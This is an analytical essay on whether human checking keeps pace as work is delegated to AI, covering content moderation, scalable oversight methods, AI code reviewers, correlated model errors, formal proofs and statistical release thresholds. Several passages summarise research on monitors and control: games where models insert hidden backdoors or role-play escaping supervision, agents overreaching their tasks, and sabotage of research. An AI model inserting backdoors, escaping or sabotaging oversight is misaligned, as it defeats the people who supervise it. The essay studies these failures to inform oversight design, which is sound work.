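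The EU has tried to fix this with a public database, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons whenever they restrict a post or an account. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and found problems at every platform. YouTube usually sent its statements within a day, but TikTok sent none on 36 days, and X sent almost none for the first 56 days. They cite earlier research which found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not describe the actions as fully automated in the database, so the automated share at those platforms depended on which source a researcher used.

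Even with better data entry, the database would not show what share of posts people check, because it covers only decisions to restrict something. It leaves out every post that a person or a program examined and left alone.

Meta's closest measure of the errors its moderation misses is prevalence, an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

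However, Meta also announced in March 2026 that AI would help to measure prevalence starting with its next reports, so part of the fall in nudity may come from the new method. Earlier, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, a kind of post that they misjudge could stay up without raising the estimate. People would have to label some of the samples independently to find such posts.

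### Why Meta is replacing reviewers

Language models have taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta plans to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) instead describes the goal as replacing 90% of staff. These goals would differ if the remaining requests take longer to review, since a tenth of the requests could then need much more than a tenth of the reviewers.

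Meta says its aim is better enforcement. In its tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Meta (2026) says that one system stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that another found twice as much sexual solicitation as people did while making over 60% fewer mistakes. It also argues that machines are better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. The Financial Times's sources believe Meta mainly wants to help pay for its investments in AI, but Meta denies this.

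According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. This standard is sensible, and the early results are plausible because software can compare far more accounts and messages than a reviewer can. But Meta chose which results to publish and doesn't say how many cases it tested.

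Some Meta employees think the company is rolling out AI moderation too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that an insider complained that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight. Contractors are the first to lose their jobs. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, is worried about systematic errors that could affect millions of decisions. The OECD classifies the change as a hazard because nobody has yet documented any harm from it.

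The Board's concern is compatible with Meta's test results. A model can make 13% fewer errors on average and still misread one group's slang in every post, whereas human reviewers would probably disagree about some of those posts. A single software fault can also cause many errors quickly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

Leaving most decisions to software may also cause problems in the longer term. Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, and YouTube said in 2020 that it needed human review both to train its software and to check it. If people handle only the hardest tenth of cases, they produce few new decisions on ordinary posts, even though slang and scams keep changing. Meta could avoid this by having people review a small random sample of everything.

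The EU's Digital Services Act allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on moderation resources, such as a minimum number of moderators. Virkkunen (2025) explained this in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, after TikTok announced changes to its moderation staff. The Act does require platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and to be transparent about automation.

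### Does a human have to hear the appeal?

Under the DSA, a platform can use software alone to remove a post. If a user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

Platforms could afford to have people read every appeal. Reading 165 million appeals over two years would take about 760 full-time staff at one minute per appeal, or about 3,800 at five minutes. TikTok and Meta alone together report more than 9,000 moderators for the EU.

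Appeals are also a good use of reviewers' time. Judging by Meta's precision figure, a reviewer rechecking Facebook's enforcement actions at random would find about 9 mistakes in 100, while platforms reverse 30 in every 100 decisions that users appeal. These reviews don't raise the human-checked share, because the removal has already taken effect. Users also have to know about a decision and care enough to contest it, and at YouTube in 2020 they appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

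Nobody has shown how much requiring human involvement improves decisions. The 30% reversal rate has no comparison group without the rule, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the appeals. A decision that is "not solely" automated could come from a reviewer who studies the post, or from one who clicks to confirm a program's recommendation. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from AI are a reason to doubt that these two kinds of review are equivalent.

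Users can take disputes to independent bodies outside the platform, which provide a partial check. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with about 65% of the removals it reviewed under the platforms' rules on restricted goods. These rates suggest that many mistakes remain after the platforms' own procedures. But the few users who pursue a dispute this far probably have unusually strong cases. The Appeals Centre received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026), compared with tens of millions of appeals to the platforms.

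The Appeals Centre also can't check everything users send it. It says that in most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it would need to review. The right to a human review also does little for users if they can't easily ask for one. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the law.

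### Does cheaper moderation lead to more of it?

A developer can ask her agents for more code when checking it gets easier, but a platform can't decide how much its users post. Cheaper moderation could indirectly raise the number of posts, for example by making livestreaming affordable in more countries, but none of the figures here measure that. They show machines taking over checks that people used to do, which can lower the share checked by humans even if the number of posts doesn't grow.

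Platforms control which posts they scan and what they act on. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms instead of removing content that someone had reported as illegal, so the platforms had a lot of discretion. Meta's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. This wider coverage, along with the detection of scams that no team used to catch, is the closest thing in moderation to a rebound, since cheaper checks reach posts that nobody would have checked before.

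But in January 2025 Meta decided to stop scanning for every kind of violation and concentrate on severe ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, because its software was raising too many false alarms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the US then fell by more than 75%. Meta cut back even though scanning had not become more expensive, so a low price per check doesn't guarantee that a company will keep checking more.

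Moderation differs most from the developer's situation in how much time reviewers have. She still had 100 minutes after the AI reviewer arrived, whereas platforms have cut reviewers' hours. Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a fall of 23%, according to Social Media Today (2026). If software had taken over half of the moderators' review requests during the same months, they would have checked half as many posts but had about 54% more time for each. If software handled nine in ten requests, Meta could cut the original staff by about 85% and still give moderators 54% more time per request. Whether it cuts that many will depend on how difficult the remaining cases are and how much money it wants to save.

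## Do scalable oversight proposals prevent the human share from falling?

Scalable oversight proposals don't prevent the human share from falling, and most aren't designed to. They are meant to help a person judge a hard piece of AI work correctly. To keep the human-checked share from falling as delegation grows, they would also have to make each judgment quicker, and there is little evidence that they do. Some lower the share by design, because they train a model to judge in the person's place. Formal proof comes closest to a solution, because software can check every step of a proof, so people only have to decide whether it proves the right thing.

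### What people still examine

The best-known proposals began as methods for training AI. Developers train a model partly by rewarding good outputs, so somebody has to decide which outputs are good. Some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer those, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues showed this can work on algorithmic problems.

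*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents argue against each other in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. If one agent relies on a false step, the other can point to it, so the person only has to settle that step. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. By judging answers directly, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is smaller. In an early experiment, the judge was a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. The original theory could require an impractical amount of computation from the honest agent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving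 and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem.

Reward modeling trains one model to predict a person's judgments and then trains another to score well on those predictions (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the recursive version, in which models trained on human preferences give feedback to other models, so each generation helps train a more capable one.

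AI critics are a simpler proposal. A model lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides which ones are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people with such lists found more flaws of every severity than people without them, but took about as long. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's list, and those alone roughly equaled the number that people found without help. People with lists therefore apparently found fewer flaws by themselves.

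| Method | What a person examines | What the person takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | How to split the question and combine the answers | The answers to the smaller questions |
| Debate | The claims in dispute | The claims that neither agent challenges |
| Recursive reward modeling | A sample of outputs, with AI help | The model's scores for all the other outputs |
| AI critics | The answer and the list of flaws | That the list includes the flaws the person would miss |

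Amplification and reward modeling both end with a model doing what the person did, so from the start people examine only a small part of the training material. Neither method specifies how much of the finished system's work people should check.

### Better judgment or more items

Experiments on scalable oversight typically test whether a person with help can judge one hard item correctly. They seldom measure how many items people will delegate once the help works. Suppose the developer now catches 60% of faults in ten-minute checks, and a new tool lets her catch 80% in the same time or 60% in four minutes. With 100 minutes and forty changes, four of them faulty, she could check ten changes more accurately and catch 0.8 faults on average, or check 25 as accurately as before and catch 1.5. Checking more changes catches more faults only if the quicker checks can detect them. Scalable oversight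 is meant for faults that people can't find unaided, and a quick check of ordinary quality would find none of those, however many changes it covered. She could also do neither and delegate more, because her checks now seem reliable.

In the critics experiment, people judged better but no faster, so the critics' help gave them no extra time to check a growing amount of delegated work. Theoretical work such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also considers the judge's time, but even a very short debate takes some time, and the total depends on the number of debates.

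Some researchers do consider volume. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* defines the goal of scalable oversight as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to write it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) ends with a formula for repeated acts of risky oversight. If each instance fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after n instances is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance drops to 50% after about 69 instances, or 69 years at one a year. Halving p doubles this to about 138 instances. But if the better method leads people to attempt four instances a year, the chance reaches 50% in about 35 years instead of 69.

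The number of tasks also matters in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), which outlines an argument that an AI research agent trained through debate would not sabotage its company's research. One of the argument's four main claims is that the setting tolerates some errors. This claim is less likely to hold as the agent takes on more tasks, even if the agent stays just as honest.

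### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

Engels and colleagues tested this in four games where one AI model supervises and another tries to defeat the supervision. They gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game, using the Elo scale from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they measured using people's votes for the chatbot answers they preferred.

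They used the results to predict how well a chain of supervision would work, with a trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link has to hold, so four links that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 66% of the time. For a final model 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, they estimated these success rates for the best chain:

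| Game | What the supervisor must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden traitor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is mostly due to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. In the code game, stronger models were more likely to insert a backdoor that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot, and many would have been obvious to a person. The researchers told the models to deceive, and no people took part, so the figures are a weak guide to real systems. Still, they suggest that a chain of AI supervisors is not yet a safe substitute for people. If people supervised only the first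 model, they would check none of the strongest model's work.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. The experiment recorded each judge's prior beliefs so that existing knowledge would not count as a success for debate. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference gives no statistical evidence that the benefit carried over. The effect of debate on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to a decline.

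On these figures, people who have read a debate are still wrong more than 40% of the time, and reading a debate surely takes longer than reading an answer. If AI judges can't replace them, each debated item uses scarce human time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to AI judging. It compares debate with showing a weaker judge the answer alone or a single adviser's arguments, and concludes that debate helps the judge reward a stronger model. The disagreement may come from the kinds of questions used, since an argument helps most when a judge can check its steps.

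Persuasive style is another difficulty. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debate turns in which the style changed but the facts, evidence and conclusion did not. If style alone can change a judge's verdict, practice at debating may make AI agents more persuasive without making judges more accurate.

### How much do people add to an AI's judgment?

A company could instead keep people for the items where they help most. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, applied this idea to fact-checking. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the human raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence worked better. Raters then have to judge for themselves,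 which probably takes longer than accepting a verdict.

The gain was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where combining human and AI answers added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have added 8.9 points, more than 20 times the actual gain.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Tasks and methods differ between studies, but as models improve, people have fewer mistakes to correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that combining judgments helps only if people and AI make different errors and there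 is a way to exploit the difference. Human input could improve accuracy on 8.9% of items, but there is no reliable way to find them, so an employer has little reason to keep the human-checked share high for the sake of accuracy.

### When the author and the checker are the same model

OpenAI has used an AI reviewer on every internal pull request, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The team chose to miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to raise findings that maximize

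P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. Suppose a real fault would cost $600, checking the comment takes $50 of the developer's attention, and a false alarm does another $100 of damage. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 21% likely to be correct. If a longer queue makes her attention four times as valuable, checking costs $200 and the threshold rises to 43%. A reviewer tuned this way would mention fewer real faults when people are busiest. That is the right choice if they would ignore the extra comments anyway, but it means that a growing volume of work can weaken the machine check as well as the human one.

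OpenAI's AI reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that sharing a model hasn't meaningfully weakened oversight. They also report, without giving a figure, that fewer merged pull requests need bug fixes later.

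But the response rates only cover faults that the reviewer noticed. If Codex makes a mistake that its reviewer can't detect, nobody gets a comment to act on. In a controlled test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious faults using far less computation than it took to write the code, although its performance fell faster on AI-written code when it had less time for reasoning. The known faults came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so this test would also leave out any fault that both reviewers miss.

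Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. The AI reviewer makes no comment on 64% of Codex's pull requests, and these are the ones a busy person would be most tempted to skip. OpenAI has since extended AI checking to agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that can approve or deny actions that would otherwise have needed the user's permission.

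### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumed a large penalty for having similar systems check each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a way to measure the similarity. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

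For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is about 0.52, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical answers. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, not just its top choice. In the paper, AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

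*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more when both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

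*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Three human forecasts would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. A team that adds a second and third AI reviewer may therefore gain much less than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent.

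There are good replies to this worry. These studies show that models give the same wrong answers, but not that a model fails to find another's mistake when it is told to look and can run the code. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys, because when two accurate models both reject the official answer, they are sometimes right. And people's mistakes aren't necessarily independent of the models' mistakes. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the human testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

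A more direct test would collect faults that were found when AI-written code failed in use, then compare how many a reviewer from the same model family catches with how many a reviewer from another family catches. Until someone publishes such a test, it is largely unknown how often an AI reviewer catches its own model's subtle mistakes.

### What a proof leaves for people to check

A formal proof avoids most of this uncertainty. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. As Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Fatigue doesn't affect the checker, and it won't miss an error just because the author did. In Gan's terms, nearly all of the checking is mechanical.

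Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much reading formal verification can save. Experts needed months to verify the first proof of the theorem, a 129-page work that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Claude wrote a version for Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person can trust the result without reading those lines, but needs to confirm that Lean's statement of the theorem matches Fermat's, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

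Software rarely has such a short statement of what it should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 90 years of full-time work to finish them.

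The team took the properties from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Each proof extends a test to every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show the tested program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 239 test programs would need about a week to review what they are all meant to show.

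That person would have several things to judge. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and the proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests call. The proofs also assume a computer with one thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory. Claude patched some of the libraries to fix bugs it had found, and a proof that the patched code doesn't crash doesn't show that it still works as intended. People had also used their judgment years earlier, when they decided what to test.

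Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to describing what the software should do and modeling the system it runs on. Their company sells such work, but *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) supports the point. In that project, AI agents translated parts of the standard Python interpreter into Lean and proved theorems about the translation. Lean can check the theorems but not whether the translation matches the original code, so the project runs both versions on tens of thousands of inputs and has a second AI agent review the work. Shared mistakes between AI models could therefore matter again in checking the translation, the one step the proof doesn't cover.

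People have probably done more formal verification as it has become easier. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that people would verify much more software once doing so became easy, and that AI-written code would increase the need for verification. By November 2026, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, judged that AI had made formal verification mainstream, but warned that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean different things by "verified". This rebound is mostly welcome because the additional work is checking.

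Whether people can keep up then depends on how many specifications they have to read. In *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft Research, a team agrees on what a change should do before an agent writes it. A proof then replaces line-by-line review, with tests where a proof isn't possible. The developer's 100 minutes would cover forty such agreements at two and a half minutes each. If she delegated eighty changes, she could properly examine the agreements for only half of them, so the elasticity condition for quicker human checks applies to specifications too. This limit doesn't apply to a general requirement such as "never crashes", which people can approve once and apply to any number of programs. But a general requirement doesn't cover what a particular program is for, and somebody has to decide that separately for each one.

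## How much must people check, and how can volume be kept within that?

The share of work that people need to check depends on what the checking is for. To learn how good the work is on average, they can check a tiny fraction of it. To stop a rare disaster, they would have to check nearly everything or know where to look. For goals between these two, people can check a smaller share without letting through more errors than before, as long as volume stays below a break-even point. That point depends mainly on how many faults the machine check catches. Limiting volume is the most direct way to stay below it, but the limits that one software project and two research conferences adopted in 2026 have not stopped volume from growing.

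### What 300 checks can show

A person who checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all items were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result is almost the same whether the 300 came from 3,000 items or from 3 million, even though the person has checked 10% of the items in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

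If one of the items would delete a customer's database, the chance that a person sees it in time equals the share checked, so it falls from 10% to 0.01%. At a 1% error rate, the number of faulty items also grows, from 30 among 3,000 to 30,000 among 3 million. Checking a smaller share is therefore harmless only if each error is easy to fix, or if something other than human reading prevents the disasters.

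The 1% figure assumes that the person notices every fault. Someone who catches 60% of them needs 500 clean checks to support the same figure, and after 300 can only conclude that the rate is below about 1.7%. The process also has to stay the same while the checks accumulate. The developer who reads ten changes a day needs six weeks to reach 300, and by then a new model may be writing the code. A firm with thirty such developers can reach 300 in a day by pooling their results. Large organizations can therefore check a smaller share of their work than small ones and know the fault rate just as well, though a pooled average can hide one team whose work is much worse.

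### The break-even volume

A hypothetical office delegates 1,000 items, of which 5% are faulty. People check half of the items and catch 60% of the faults in that half, so they find 15 of the 50 faults and 35 escape. The office then adds an AI reviewer that catches 80% of faults, and delegation triples to 3,000 items. The AI reviewer misses 30 of the 150 faults. People now check a random 10% of the items and catch about two of those 30, so about 28 escape.

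People now check 10% of items, down from 50%, but fewer errors escape in total. With the new checks, 9.4 errors escape per 1,000 items, compared with 35 before. Total errors would return to their old level if volume grew to about 3.7 times the original (35/9.4).

Human checks contribute very little to this result. If people checked nothing, 30 errors would escape instead of 28, and the break-even point would be 3.5 times the original volume. Their 300 checks are more useful for estimating how many faults the AI reviewer misses, but the estimate is imprecise. At 3,000 items, the office is better off than before only if the AI reviewer catches at least 75% of faults. If people find two faults in 300 checks and usually catch 60% of the faults in the items they check, the error rate after the AI review could still be as high as 3.5%. The AI reviewer would then have caught only 30% of faults,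 and far more errors would be escaping than before.

The calculation also assumes that one check's misses are unrelated to another's. That is probably too optimistic for AI models, given the research on correlated errors. The table shows how much this assumption affects the result.

| Checks on the new volume | Errors escaping per 1,000 items | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer catches 80%, people check a random 10% | 9.4 | 3.7 times |
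| Same, but people catch only 20% of the faults the AI missed | 9.8 | 3.6 times |
| AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots and catches 60% | 18.8 | 1.9 times |
| Second AI reviewer added, with unrelated misses | 1.9 | 19 times |
| Second AI reviewer added, but it catches only 30% of what the first missed | 6.6 | 5.3 times |

When people read only a tenth of the work, it hardly matters whether they miss the same faults as the AI. It matters much more if the AI reviewer shares a blind spot with the AI author, because that halves the volume the office can allow. Adding a second AI reviewer appears to allow nineteen times the original volume if its misses are unrelated to the first one's, but only about five times if they mostly overlap. An office that assumed the misses were unrelated, without testing the two reviewers together, could therefore let volume grow far past the real limit.

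The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's test with planted commands. The human testers let 910 through and the classifier 116, so with the classifier an agent could issue nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. That multiple would fall to 3.6 if the classifier were compared with a more careful person who refused 60% of the commands. The testers and the classifier both missed 110 of the commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been unrelated, so they missed the same commands only slightly more often than chance would predict.

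### Choosing what people read

People can catch more faults in the same time if they read the riskiest work instead of a random sample. Meta's older risk score placed about 85% of the changes that caused severe incidents in the half it rated riskiest. If the office used an equally good score to choose which 500 of its original 1,000 items to check, people would find about 25 faults instead of 15.

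For rare disasters, a risk score is the only realistic way to make human reading useful. If the score places the disastrous item in the riskiest 1% nine times out of ten, people who check that 1% have a 90% chance of seeing it, compared with a 1% chance if they check a random 1%. But it is hard to know whether a score is that good, because testing it requires past disasters, and there are few. Checking only the high-risk items also leaves people with no information about the rest. A random audit of the low-risk items fills this gap and shows whether the score has gone out of date.

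Letting individual users decide which actions they review seems to work badly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions one at a time with people who wrote rules for which actions to allow, block or send to them for approval. In the first randomized sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond the agent's task) than one-at-a-time approval did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

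In this experiment, people who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach that their rules referred to them, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The rule writers may have seen a different mix of cases, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made anyone careless. But it gives little reason to expect people to check more carefully just because they have fewer checks to do.

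Better information can help people catch more problems without checking a larger share of the work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval prompts for cases where each action looks acceptable but the sequence does something forbidden. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one designed to make the consequences clear. At those rates, people using the second prompt could receive about 2.3 times as many unsafe requests before they approved as many as people using the first.

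Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts, and the design itself may have added little. A plain chronological log with the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the new prompt, 86% instead of 92%. If the extra information takes longer to read, people who are short of time will lose some of the benefit.

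### Planting faults to measure the checks

Measuring a catch rate takes far fewer checks with planted faults than with random audits, because most items in a random audit have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the office plants 300 faults and its AI reviewer finds 240. The catch rate is then between about 75% and 84%, with 95% confidence. That is just precise enough to show that the tripled volume is acceptable, which 300 random checks could not do. Since planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, the office still needs to audit some ordinary work.

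Planting faults for people to find may also keep them alert, but perhaps only if the faults are frequent. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed about a third of the threats. The players knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, missed 86% of the planted commands.

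The commands and the people also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of frequency alone. No employer would want a third of a reviewer's work to be fake, and we don't know how much of the alertness seen in the game would remain at the lower rate that Yin and colleagues propose.

### Releasing only what passes a tested threshold

Many AI systems already have one model score another's work, so an obvious rule is to release high-scoring work unread and send the rest to people. But it is hard to know how high the score must be. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a method that uses human checks to set the threshold before any work is released unread.

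In this setup, one model answers a question and a second model, the verifier, gives the answer a score from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. They can repeat this for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within the allowed rounds, the system releases it. Otherwise, a human expert does the task.

The method works in three steps:

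1. Experts judge a sample of answers that the candidate rules would release.
2. A statistical test calculates, for each rule, how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were at the limit, which is 5% in the main experiment. The method approves a rule only if this is very unlikely. It tests thirty rules at once, so it sets a stricter standard than it would for a single one, because otherwise a bad rule could easily pass by luck.
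3. The method picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it can approve none, people do everything.

Cho and Sun prove that, with the settings they use, the chance of picking a rule that breaks the 5% limit is at most 10%. They tried the method on about 8,500 questions about company financial reports. The verifier's scores alone turned out to be a poor guide:

| Release rule | Answers released unread | Errors among released answers |
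|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.90, three rounds in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Score of at least 0.95, five rounds in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score, three rounds in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Rule chosen after 1,000 expert judgments | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Rule chosen after 5,000 expert judgments | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The 2.5% is an average over 30 repetitions of the experiment. In 27 of them, 1,000 judgments were too few to approve any rule, and people did all the work. In the other three, the method chose the rule of releasing an answer as soon as it gets one perfect score, which is also the rule it nearly always chose after 5,000 judgments. The additional judgments provided the evidence needed to approve that rule, which was just as safe without them.

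The number of judgments needed depends on how far the true error rate is below the limit, not on how many questions the organization will answer later. It grows with the inverse square of that margin. In a simulation with a 10% limit, 600 judgments were enough when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was 1 point below. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this dependence. A more accurate AI therefore needs less human checking to justify delegation.

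This is the most rigorous of the remedies, and when it fails, it sends more work to people. When Cho and Sun limited the test to 1,676 especially hard questions, 800 judgments were not enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, so every question went to people. If an office starts delegating harder work and recalibrates, the method will release less of it.

But people still handle about three-quarters of the questions under this method, so volume can grow by only 32% before they have as much work as they started with. The 5,000 judgments also take time. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as producing one, the method makes up that time only after about 21,000 questions. The guarantee holds only while both models and the mix of questions stay the same, and it covers the average error rate, not how bad any single error can be. The experiment also used a corrected answer key instead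 of live experts, who would sometimes misjudge an answer.

### Limiting how much comes in

All of these remedies get more out of a given amount of human attention. Naito argues that such gains only delay overload if the load on reviewers keeps compounding. Suppose the load grows 30% a year and review capacity is otherwise fixed. Doubling capacity then delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a one-time 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. A binding limit on submissions instead slows the growth itself.

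The argument depends on capacity growing more slowly than load. If AI tools made human reviewers 30% faster every year, the load in this example would never catch up with their capacity. Naito considers such gains unlikely in fields such as patent examination, where a person is accountable for each decision. In simulations with assumed growth rates, Naito's proposal to limit the load that people may submit for review delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Naito describes this limit, too, as a way to gain time.

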